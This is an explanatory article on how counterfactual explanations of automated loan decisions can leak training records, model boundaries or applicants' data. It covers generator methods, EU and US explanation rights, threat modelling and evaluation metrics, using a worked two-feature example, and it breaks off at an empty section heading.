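# Counterfactual Explanations and Privacy: Informing Users Without Exposing Training Data or the Model

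## What a counterfactual explanation tells a user and what it can give away

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for an automated decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year learns that they would have got it on £45,000. This can help the person understand the decision, contest it or act on it, and it requires no knowledge of how the software works. Wachter and colleagues noted that companies withhold explanations partly to keep trade secrets and partly to protect other people's privacy. Counterfactuals seemed to suit these companies because they disclose very little. Researchers have since studied how much they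 can reveal.

The software in such cases is usually a classifier, a program that takes facts about a person, called features, and returns one of a few outcomes, here approval or refusal. Engineers build it by running a training procedure that adjusts numerical weights until the outcomes fit a collection of past cases, the training data. For a lender, these are the records of earlier customers, including whether each one repaid. The trained classifier divides all possible applications into an approved region and a refused region, separated by the decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation has to name a point on the approved side of that boundary, and the records of real people determined where the boundary lies.

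### A loan model with two features

Consider a lender that looks only at income, in units of £10,000, and savings, in units of £1,000. It approves an application when

3 · income + 4 · savings − 25 ≥ 0.

An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £1,000 is at the point (3, 1). Her score is 9 + 4 − 25 = −12, so the lender refuses. The decision boundary is the straight line where the score is zero. She would have been approved at any of the infinitely many points on or beyond that line, and the generator, the algorithm that produces counterfactuals, has to pick one.

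Most generators treat the choice as a problem of minimisation. In the form that Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, give it, the generator looks among the permitted changed inputs x′ for the one that minimises

loss(f(x′), wanted outcome) + λ · cost(x, x′).

Here x is the person's input and f is the classifier. The loss is large when the classifier's answer for x′ is far from the wanted outcome, and the cost grows with the distance between x and x′. "Permitted" rules out changes that nobody can make, such as getting younger. λ sets the weight of the cost relative to the loss. Suppose the loss is the number of points by which an application falls short, and the cost is the summed change in the two features. Each extra unit of savings then removes four points of loss and adds λ in weighted cost. If λ is below 4, the search raises savings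 to 4, where it reaches the boundary. If λ is above 4, the search returns the refused application unchanged. Wachter and colleagues instead multiply the loss by λ, and raise λ over successive runs until the classifier's answer for x′ is close enough to the wanted outcome.

The choice of distance measure matters as much as λ. The table shows three changes that would bring the applicant to the boundary, with the straight-line distance and the summed distance (the change in income plus the change in savings) for each.

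| Change | Income | Savings | Straight-line distance | Summed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | £44,400 | £2,920 | 2.40 | 3.36 |
| Savings alone | £30,000 | £4,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Income alone | £70,000 | £1,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The nearest approved point by straight-line distance is (4.44, 2.92), which would require her to change both income and savings. The smallest change by summed distance raises savings from 1 to 4 and leaves income unchanged. Wachter and colleagues preferred summed distance because it tends to leave most features unchanged, and a short list of changes is easier to follow.

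The ranking also depends on the units. If the lender counted savings in hundreds of pounds, the savings route would be 30 units long and the income route 4, so the advice would switch to the income route. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the feature's values in a data set and their median. A change then counts as large when it is large compared with how much real people differ. This correction is sensible, but it brings a statistic of the data into the explanation.

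### Counterfactuals and recourse

Recourse is a set of changes that a person can make to obtain the outcome they were refused. A counterfactual such as "savings of £4,000" does not always supply it, because it describes a different situation without necessarily giving the person a way to reach it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) showed in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that a model may offer some people no recourse because it relies on features they cannot alter. For linear models such as the lender's, their method searches a list of feasible actions and returns either the easiest one that works or a proof that none does. One action on their sample list for a refused borrower is to cut current debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

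Features also affect one another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, facing a lender that approves when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who treats the nearest counterfactuals as advice would try to add $25,000 to their salary or $5,000 to their savings. But if people in this population save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 in savings, which is exactly enough for approval. The salary counterfactual therefore overstates the raise needed by $15,000. In other settings, the side effects of a change can cancel its benefit, so that a person follows the advice and still gets an unfavorable decision.

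*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) accordingly treats minimal-effort recommendations as the main goal and nearest counterfactuals as secondary. Such recommendations require a correct causal model. Karimi and colleagues assume a complete one with no hidden common causes, which few lenders could specify. The distinction between recommendations and counterfactuals matters less for privacy than for the applicant, because anyone who applies the recommended changes and their side effects to the applicant's original input gets an input that the lending model approves, which is a counterfactual.

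### Three families of generator

What a counterfactual generator can leak depends heavily on where it gets its values. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks Against Synthetic Data* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides generators into perturbation-based and instance-based methods. Generators that sample from a learned model of the data are different enough to be treated as a third family.

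A perturbation-based generator repeatedly adjusts an input until the decision changes. The method of Wachter and colleagues starts at random values and uses gradient descent, moving in the direction in which the objective falls fastest. It repeats this from several starting points and keeps the best result. The procedure can produce people who could not exist. On a law-school data set that coded race as 0 or 1, a version using plain squared distance produced students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4, and the researchers had to force the variable back to 0 or 1.

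*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) extended the approach to several counterfactuals at once. Its method, DiCE, uses gradient descent on a loss that favours counterfactuals that reach the wanted outcome, stay close to the person and differ from each other. The measure of difference is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is zero when they coincide and approaches one as they move apart. For the loan applicant, "savings of £4,000" and "income of £70,000" are 7 units apart in summed distance and score 0.98. Users can also fix or cap a feature, so an applicant who knows her pay will not rise can ask for counterfactuals that keep her income the same.

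Instance-based generators take values from stored records instead. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) finds the most similar real record that the model correctly places in the other class. It then copies that record's values into the person's input one feature at a time until the decision flips, each time choosing the feature that best serves a chosen goal, such as changing as few features as possible. Suppose the nearest approved record belongs to a customer with an income of £40,000 and savings of £4,500. Copying her income gives the point (4, 1), which scores −9. Copying her savings gives (3, 4.5), which scores 2, so NICE stops there and reports that savings of £4,500 would have been enough. That is true, but the figure is £500 higher than necessary and is another customer's exact balance. The method always finds an answer, because in the worst case it copies the whole record,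 which is already on the approved side.

Brughmans and colleagues also describe a version without the copying steps, which returns the neighbouring record itself. They consider this an advantage because a real case is plausible by definition. But they also say in their introduction that counterfactuals let a company explain decisions without disclosing private data, and their simplest version contradicts this when the stored records come from real customers.

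The DiCE software later gained a method of the same kind, DiCE-kdtree, named after the data structure it uses to look up neighbours quickly. In DiCE's tutorial *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, which uses census income data, the method returns four people from the data set for a query about a 27-year-old blue-collar worker, and the output includes their row numbers. The results need not be exact copies, because by default a final step moves numerical values back towards the person's own for as long as the new decision holds. The developers evidently knew that the method depends on the records, since it is disabled in the mode meant for private data, with an error message saying that it needs the entire training set.

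Generative methods fall between these two. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduces C-CHVAE, which uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the record from it. To explain a refusal, C-CHVAE encodes the applicant, shifts the code slightly, decodes the result into a new profile and runs the classifier on it. It repeats this until the decision changes, holding fixed the features that the person cannot alter. Because the decoder is trained to rebuild customers' records, its profiles tend to resemble real ones. The paper contrasts two suggestions for a 22-year-old without a degree. One is to reduce card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and add 400 to savings. The other is to quadruple a monthly income of $2,500 and pay off three of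 five loans. C-CHVAE aims for more ordinary suggestions, like the first.

C-CHVAE does not look up stored records when it generates a counterfactual, so it is not designed to return a training record. This protection is limited because a generative model can fit its training records so closely that its output clusters around them. Babaei and colleagues start from this possibility when they treat a set of counterfactuals as if it were synthetic data. Perturbation methods are further removed from the records, though they still search a classifier trained on them.

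### What may need protection

"Privacy" covers several different things here, and a generator can be safe for one of them and careless with another.

- **Who was in the training data.** If a lender trained its model only on people who had fallen behind on payments, learning that a neighbour's record was among them is already damaging. Attempts to find out go by the name of membership inference. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a reason why counterfactuals might help: training tends to push the boundary away from the cases the model learned from, so an unusually distant counterfactual hints that the person was one of them.
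- **The contents of real records.** The £4,500 that NICE borrowed is a small case. A whole record is worse, because someone who knows a customer's age, job and town may recognise her in it and read off the rest. Matching a released record to a named person in this way is linkage.
- **The model itself.** A lender may have paid a great deal for its model, and may fear applicants who learn to game it. Model extraction means building a copy from the model's answers. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, point to earlier experiments in which attackers built close copies from counterfactuals after only a limited number of queries.
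- **The data of the person asking.** To get an explanation the applicant has to submit her income and savings, and the explanation repeats whatever it does not change. Anyone who sees the letter learns about her, as does anyone with access to the service that produced it.

On the loan model, a perturbation generator that reports savings of £4,000 does not copy anyone's record, but it reveals the position of the boundary to the nearest pound. DiCE-kdtree without its final step might report a customer's actual record from well inside the approved region, which would reveal less about the boundary but expose that customer completely.

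### Differential privacy, post-processing and k-anonymity

Differential privacy is one of three ideas from privacy research that recur in attempts to limit these leaks. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in a single record, the probability of any output on one is at most e^ε times its probability on the other. When ε, the privacy budget, is 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 1.1. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 10 it is roughly 22,000, which by itself gives almost no protection. Differential privacy requires randomness. A generator that always returns the nearest approved record fails for every ε, because it returns the £40,000 customer's record with certainty when she is in the data and never when she is not.

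Post-processing a differentially private output, with any computation that does not use the private data again, preserves the privacy guarantee. If a lender trains its classifier with differential privacy, a search that uses only that classifier and the applicant's input adds no risk to the training records beyond ε. NICE would lose this benefit on the same classifier because it takes its values from the stored records.

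k-anonymity is a property of released records and not of the algorithm behind them. A release is k-anonymous when each record in it matches at least k people on their identifying details, such as age and postcode. A lender can get there by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands and postcodes with regions until the groups are large enough. This makes linkage harder, but it says nothing about the remaining columns. If all k people in a group defaulted, anyone who knows that a neighbour belongs to it knows that he defaulted.

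### Protective and informative

Yang and colleagues ask how to generate counterfactuals that are "both *protective* and *informative*", and propose a method that adds noise to an autoencoder. They see counterfactuals as riskier than other explanations because a counterfactual "directly reveals the decision boundaries at local points".

In the loan example, one letter can reveal the entire rule to someone who knows that the rule is linear and that the generator uses straight-line distance. Suppose the lender reports the nearest approved point to (3, 1), which is (4.44, 2.92). The step between them is 1.44 units of income and 1.92 of savings, a ratio of 3 to 4. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the step gives the line's direction and the approved point gives its position. If the lender recommends changing savings alone, recovering the rule takes two letters.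 The first applicant's letter gives the point (3, 4). A second applicant with an income of £50,000 and savings of £1,000 would be told that £2,500 in savings is enough, which gives (5, 2.5), and the two points fix the line. Real models have more features and curved boundaries, so copying them takes many more answers, but each answer still helps locate the boundary.

The same exactness makes the explanation useful to the applicant. She wants to know that £4,000 is enough so that she doesn't save more than she has to. The lender could tell her £5,000 instead, which would still get her the loan and would reveal the boundary less precisely, but she would save £1,000 more than she needed to. Plausibility, meaning how closely a counterfactual resembles real cases, may work similarly, since the surest way to make a suggestion realistic is to stay close to somebody's actual record. But some leaks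 don't help the applicant. When NICE tells her to save £4,500, she saves £500 more than she needed to, and the figure she receives is another customer's bank balance.

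## Deciding what to tell the user, what to protect and against whom

A lender that refuses someone has to work out what it must tell them before it can decide what to withhold. In the European Union, much of the answer comes from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, but it refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

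An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should give the customer its formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different inputs earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check this information. These disclosures would have revealed the model and probably other people's data.

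In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used, and it must be concise and clear enough for her to give her view of the decision and contest it. The agency must explain the decision even if its system is complex, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not count as an explanation, because neither would be concise or intelligible.

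The Court added that the Viennese judges could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, and it is the best legal support the method has. But the Court only permitted the judges to find this, and it did not require the variation to be the smallest one or one that the customer could make. A firm could therefore meet this standard without offering recourse.

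Suppose the lender with the two-feature model is subject to EU law and writes to the refused applicant: "Savings of £4,000 would have been enough." The letter describes a variation and its result, but it doesn't reveal that the lender also used her income, because the generator left income unchanged. Sparsity makes a counterfactual easy to read, but here it hides something she is entitled to know. Adding "we looked at your income and your savings" fixes this and reveals very little about the model. Because the explanation must reflect what was "actually applied", the lender could truthfully write that savings of £5,000 would have been enough, but not that she needed £5,000. The judgment does not specify how precise the figure has to be.

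The Court of Justice held that if a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant receives. An Austrian law ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case. It also repeated its earlier view that firms should, where possible, choose a way of communicating that doesn't infringe other people's rights. This counts against a generator such as NICE, which would put another customer's bank balance in the letter even though the lender could calculate a figure without it.

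### Article 86 and American refusal notices

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The GDPR right concerns decisions a computer makes alone, so Article 86 should matter most where a loan officer uses the model's output to decide. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

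At the end of 2026, it is unclear how far applicants can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, does not postpone it. However, the regulation postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for credit-scoring systems. Those sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that until then it has no "high-risk" system to explain. The amended Act also exempts operators of systems already in service by that date unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders retrain their models often, and it is unclear when retraining amounts to a significant change. For now, a refused applicant has a much stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

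In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can serve as a reason. Our applicant might learn only that her savings were a problem, which reveals far less about the model's decision boundary than a counterfactual does but leaves her to guess how much to save.

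### Three sets of interests

The letter affects the applicant, the firm and the past borrowers whose records are in the model's training data. The borrowers gain nothing from it, so their only interest is that it doesn't expose them.

The three parties' interests are easy to confuse because a single legal procedure covers both trade secrets and other people's data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) likewise discusses leaks of company secrets alongside leaks of personal information. But a company's wish to keep its model secret is a matter of confidentiality rather than privacy. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of privacy attacks whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", makes this distinction when it defines model extraction. It includes extraction partly because an attacker can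 use a copied model to go after personal data.

Keeping the loan model's rule secret can also protect an applicant's privacy. Suppose a letting agent has sent the lender two invented applications and worked out from the replies that the boundary is 3 · income + 4 · savings = 25. A prospective tenant then shows the agent her refusal letter with her income blacked out. The agent can still read that savings of £4,000 would have been enough at her current income, and solves 3 · income + 16 = 25 to find that she earns £30,000.

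A measure that protects one party often does nothing for another. Oksuz and colleagues point out that training with differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training records, but doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. It also doesn't protect the details a new applicant submits.

### Whether a firm may withhold the boundary

The firm's main argument for secrecy is that applicants could game the decision. An applicant who learns that she needs £4,000 in savings could borrow £3,000 from a relative, show the lender her bank statement and return the money the next day. She would then get a loan based on savings she doesn't have, and the lender's other customers might pay for the defaults that follow. Allana and colleagues raise a version of this worry about counterfactuals, which show an adversary what change of input would alter the result. A rival could also copy the model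 and avoid the cost of building one. As the letting agent example showed, keeping the boundary secret sometimes protects applicants too.

However, an applicant who reads the letter and actually saves another £3,000 has become the kind of customer the lender wants. Gaming is a problem only when a feature is easy to fake, and the lender can make this one harder to fake by asking for the average balance over six months. Secrecy also hides mistakes. The Austrian customer was refused despite a score that suggested very good credit, and without an explanation she couldn't find out whether the score or the refusal was wrong. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see the logic of a decision can't detect errors or discrimination in it. It wants firms that decline to explain to say why within a short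 deadline.

BEUC wants people to learn more than a counterfactual would tell them, including the purpose of the system, the specific data it used and how those data produced the outcome. A counterfactual can omit what matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. If the lender also deducted points for living in certain postcodes, "savings of £4,000 would have been enough" would still be true, but the applicant would never learn that her address had counted against her. With a list of the features used, she would at least know to ask about her address.

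The firm has good reason not to publish its whole rule, but little reason to withhold one point on the boundary from an applicant. She needs that point, and on its own it is of little use to a rival. The danger arises when one person collects many points, which suggests that the firm should try limiting the number of answers per person before it makes every letter vague. Such a limit is hard to enforce because, as Oksuz and colleagues note, someone copying a model from a small number of counterfactuals can look like an ordinary customer and can spread the requests over several identities.

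### Writing a threat statement

Whether a letter is safe depends on who might misuse it and what else they have. Oksuz and colleagues examined 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen were about copying a model, nine about identifying training records and four about reconstructing private information about a person, with one study counted in both of the first two groups. The researchers criticize many papers for describing the attacker's access only as "black-box", meaning that the attacker can't look inside the model. That label covers both a service that returns only an approval or refusal and one that returns the model's gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to each feature. The gradient of the loan model's score is (3, 4), so a single answer would disclose both weights.

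They propose describing an attack by six entries instead:

T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

G is the attacker's goal, including the asset under threat. K_M is what the attacker knows about the model, such as its form or its training data. O is the prediction output, which may be a decision or a detailed score. A_E is how the attacker gets explanations. K_D is auxiliary data, meaning anything useful the attacker already has. Q is the query budget and whether the attacker can choose each query based on earlier answers. Two attacks are comparable only if they match on the entries that matter for their goal.

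The main new entry in the table is the one for acquiring explanations. Oksuz and colleagues found in the literature five ways to acquire them, and each calls for different controls. The examples in the table apply them to the lender.

| Route | What it could look like at the lender | Controls that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | Someone submits an application and receives a letter | Less revealing letters; query limits tied to a verified identity |
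| Attacker-derived | A rival collects approvals and refusals, trains a copy and computes counterfactuals from it | Protection of the decisions as well as the letters |
| Secondary disclosure | An applicant shares her letter, or someone steals it | Access controls, encryption and short retention periods |
| Privileged access | A contractor debugging the model sees how much each training record influenced it | Limits on access to training data and internal tools |
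| Released global artefact | The lender publishes a simplified model that imitates the real one | A privacy test before publication |

A lender can't remove the risk just by no longer sending explanation letters, because a rival can build a copy of the model from its decisions alone. Publication is hard to undo, so a model needs to be tested before it is published.

Secondary disclosure is easy to overlook because the lender has done nothing wrong in sending the letter. The survey describes an attack by Luo and colleagues that uses the same two steps as the letting agent. The attacker first sends invented inputs to a service that returns Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and learns from them how explanations depend on inputs. The attacker then uses another customer's explanation to estimate that customer's private details. The researchers tested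 this on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The customer's record need not have been in the training data, so measures that stop a model from memorising its training records don't prevent the attack.

### Caller, data subject and adversary

Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to name three roles separately. The caller sends the request, the data subject is the person whose record the system explains, and the adversary is the one trying to learn something. An attacker often fills all three roles by querying a system with their own record. But with the stolen letter, the applicant is both caller and data subject, and the adversary has never contacted the lender about her. Checking the caller's identity would not prevent the theft, because the applicant made the request herself.

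The roles are split differently when a man enters his neighbour's income and savings on the lender's website to find out whether the model was trained on her record. He is the caller and the adversary, and she is the data subject. Here an identity check could stop him. In a third case, the lender uses NICE, and an honest applicant receives a letter containing somebody else's balance. The applicant is the caller and the data subject, there is no adversary, and the person harmed has none of the three roles. A threat statement therefore also has to specify, as part of the goal, whose information is at stake.

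### Marginal leakage

Some of what an attacker learns would have been available without explanations. The lender has to tell applicants whether it has approved them, and each decision carries information about the model. What the letters add is their marginal leakage, which Oksuz and colleagues write as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

M measures the attack's success, A is the attack, o is the prediction output, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's other knowledge and Q is the query budget. The formula compares the same attacker with and without explanations. For membership inference, M could be the share of true members found at a 1% false-alarm rate. For model extraction, it could be the copy's fidelity after 100 queries, or researchers could fix the fidelity and count the queries that explanations save.

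The comparison fails if the attacker also changes search method. Suppose an attacker wants to know, to the nearest pound, how much savings someone on £30,000 needs, and already knows that £1,000 is too little and £10,000 is enough. The attacker could submit applications with savings of £1,001, £1,002 and so on, and get the first approval on the 3,000th. A single letter gives the same figure, so it seems to save 2,999 applications. But by trying the middle of the remaining range each time, the attacker could have found the figure in at most 14 applications without any letter. The letter therefore saves at most 13 applications, and almost all of the apparent leakage came from the poor search method.

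If the lender rounded every figure in the letter up to the next £1,000, the letter would still reveal the boundary to within £1,000. Someone without the letter could find the same £1,000 band in at most four applications by repeatedly halving the range, so the letter would save them at most three.

In published attacks, too, it can be hard to tell how much the explanations contribute. Liu and colleagues identify training images by masking the regions an explanation marks as most or least relevant and measuring how the model's confidence falls. This works well, but the attack still beat older methods by a wide margin when they ignored explanations and chose regions by dividing each image into segments. The explanations therefore account for only part of the improvement. Yan and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by training copies of image classifiers with and without explanations, using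 otherwise similar designs. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points or less on small pictures of digits and clothing, and by 7 to 9 points on colour photographs.

A fair baseline should therefore include every attack technique that doesn't need an explanation. Even then, a service with zero marginal leakage can still be unsafe, because the decisions alone may already reveal who was in the training data. The lender needs the total leakage, the first term of the formula, to judge how exposed people are, and the marginal leakage to judge whether changing the letters would help.

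Oksuz and colleagues turn these points into a list of ten things that a study should report. Five describe the threat: the asset and what the attack outputs; knowledge of the model, separately from the prediction output; the explanation and its route; the three roles; and the auxiliary data, including how closely they match the real data. The other five concern the results. Researchers should count the requests sent and, where it matters, the model evaluations behind each one, since a service may run the model many times to produce one explanation. They should include a prediction-only baseline, use measures suited to the attack, and show how results vary across records and models. If they test a defence, they should also name the channels it leaves open.

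### A threat statement for the lender

Suppose the lender takes applications through a website that replies within seconds. It sends a decision without a score. If it refuses the loan, it also sends a letter stating how much savings would have been enough. It checks the details only when a customer signs for a loan, so anyone can enter invented figures. The lender might then write down three threats, using its own guesses for the budgets.

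| | A curious neighbour | A rival lender | A letting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn whether a named woman's record trained the model | Copy the model | Learn a prospective tenant's income |
| Model knowledge | The two features | The two features, but not the form of the rule | The two features, and that the rule is linear |
| Prediction output | Approval or refusal | Approval or refusal | Approval or refusal |
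| Route to explanations | Target-released | Target-released | Target-released for two invented applications, then secondary disclosure |
| Auxiliary data | Her income and savings; figures for similar people | Its own customers' records | The tenant's name and letter |
| Query budget | One application in her name and 100 invented ones | 500 applications under 20 identities, each chosen after the last reply | Two applications |
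| Caller | The neighbour | The rival | The agent, then the tenant |
| Data subject | The woman | Nobody real | Nobody real, then the tenant |
| Adversary | The neighbour | The rival | The agent |
| Measure of success | True members found at a 1% false-alarm rate | Fidelity as the number of queries grows | Error in the estimated income |

Each of the first two attacks should be compared with a baseline that uses the same applications and auxiliary data but not the letters. For the letting agent, the natural baseline is a guess based on public income statistics and the fact that the lender refused her.

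Filling in the table affects which protections the lender chooses. Verifying identities before replying would stop the neighbour from posing as the woman and make the rival's 20 identities harder to obtain. It would do little about the agent, who needs only two replies of their own before the tenant hands over her letter. Rounding the savings figure would help more against the agent. If her letter named £4,000 and the agent knew that the lender rounded up to the next £1,000, the agent could narrow her income only to between £30,000 and just over £43,000, even with the exact rule.

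The query budgets are the least reliable entries, because the lender can't tell how many identities a rival controls. It should run the copying test over a range of budgets and look for the budget at which the copy becomes good enough to use.

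## Measuring whether a counterfactual helps the person who receives it

Rounding the savings figure up to the next £1,000 would make it harder for a letting agent to work out a tenant's income, but some applicants would then save more than they need to. Whether rounding is worthwhile depends on how much the exact figure helps applicants. Researchers mostly judge helpfulness with measures calculated from the model and the data. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* that a 2021 review found only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods involved users, and only 7% involved users in comparing methods.

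### Scoring the loan letter

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the wanted outcome for it. Under the lender's rule, 3 · income + 4 · savings − 25 ≥ 0, savings of £4,000 give our applicant a score of exactly zero, and she gets the loan. At £3,990 the score is −0.04 and she doesn't. Published validity rates count different things, so comparing them requires care. *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues) uses each generator to produce five counterfactuals per person and counts a success if at least one is valid, so a generator could score 100% while four-fifths of its suggestions fail. If an explanation gives ranges instead of single values, the matching measure is pureness, the share of points in the range that the model approves.

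A validity rate can also leave out people who get no counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a widely available generator on 2,108 test cases about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The generator found a valid counterfactual for 991, or 47%.

Proximity is how small the total change is. With each feature scaled by its median absolute deviation (MAD), it is

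proximity(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ,

where the sum runs over the features. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the lender has data on only five past customers:

| Customer | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | £1,500 |
| B | £30,000 | £500 |
| C | £40,000 | £4,500 |
| D | £50,000 | £9,000 |
| E | £80,000 | £3,000 |

The median income is £40,000. The customers' incomes differ from it by £20,000, £10,000, zero, £10,000 and £40,000, and the median difference is £10,000. The same steps give £1,500 for savings. Saving another £3,000 is therefore a change of 2 units, and earning another £40,000 is a change of 4.

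Sparsity is the number of features that change. One way to measure plausibility is by the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training records. Liedeker and colleagues average over the five nearest. Because there are so few customers here, the next table uses only the nearest one, with the same scaled distance. The last row is customer C's record, the explanation that a generator returning stored cases would give.

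| Counterfactual | Features changed | Straight-line distance | Scaled distance | Distance to nearest real record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income £44,400, savings £2,920 | 2 | 2.40 | 2.72 | 1.49 |
| Savings £4,000 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Income £70,000 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.33 |
| Income £40,000, savings £4,500 (customer C) | 2 | 3.64 | 3.33 | 0 |

Proximity conflicts with sparsity when it is measured by straight-line distance. The nearest point changes two features, while the savings route changes only one but is 25% further away. Scaling removes the conflict because it makes the savings route the nearest of the four as well. Plausibility creates a worse problem, because a generator gets the best possible score, zero, by returning another customer's record. A lender that ranked its generators by plausibility alone would put the one with the worst leak first.

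Actionability is whether the person can make the change. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) defines a counterfactual as actionable if it leaves fixed features alone and moves the others only in permitted directions, and as feasible if it also respects known causal links, such as the link between a raise and savings. All four rows of the table pass the actionability test if the lender's only rule is that income and savings may rise. But saving £3,000 means putting aside £250 a month for a year, while raising an income from £30,000 to £70,000 probably means a different career. The test helps rule out absurd advice but gives little indication of how hard the remaining advice is to follow.

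Diversity is how much the options differ when a person gets several. Wachter and colleagues thought a varied set would often be more informative than the single closest counterfactual. On DiCE's measure, using the scaled distance, "savings of £4,000" and "savings of £4,100" would score 0.12, compared with 0.98 for the savings and income routes. Liedeker and colleagues instead use "diversity" to mean the degree to which the features changed within one counterfactual are statistically independent of each other. Diversity results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

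### Robustness to retraining

Our applicant may need a year to save £3,000, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. A counterfactual is robust if it stays valid afterwards. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, look for the change that costs least under the worst model the lender might plausibly move to:

minimise over x′ the maximum over θ′ of [loss(f_θ′(x′), wanted outcome) + λ · cost(x, x′)], where ‖θ′ − θ‖ₚ ≤ α.

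Here θ is the list of the model's current weights, θ′ is the list after retraining, and α is the largest change to guard against. The value of p determines how changes to individual weights are combined. With p = 1, the sizes of the changes can total at most α, while with p = ∞, every weight can change by up to α at once.

Suppose that in the loan model α = 0.5, only the weights on income and savings can change, and the applicant must still get the loan in the worst case. If the changes to the two weights can total at most 0.5, the worst case is a fall of 0.5 in the savings weight. She then needs savings of s thousand pounds, where 9 + 3.5s ≥ 25, so she needs £4,572. If each weight can fall by 0.5, the condition is 7.5 + 3.5s ≥ 25, and she needs £5,000.

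The burden added by robustness depends heavily on what the lender wants to guard against. Kyaw and colleagues compared the two assumptions on German credit data, using logistic regression and an α of 0.5 for both. With λ at 0.01, the quantity in square brackets averaged 0.20 under the shared allowance and 0.62 when every weight could change.

The higher figure also makes the model's decision boundary harder to locate, so the safety margin could help both the applicant and a lender that wants to keep its model secret. However, someone who knew how the lender had calculated the higher figure could work backwards to the original one.

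If the lender promised to honour its counterfactual, the applicant would be spared the extra £1,000. Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should hold firms to their counterfactuals, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) recount in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Someone who made the recommended changes would then get the loan even if the model had changed. The lender would carry the risk of retraining, which seems fair because it decides when to retrain, though it would presumably want the promise to expire.

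### Features and actions

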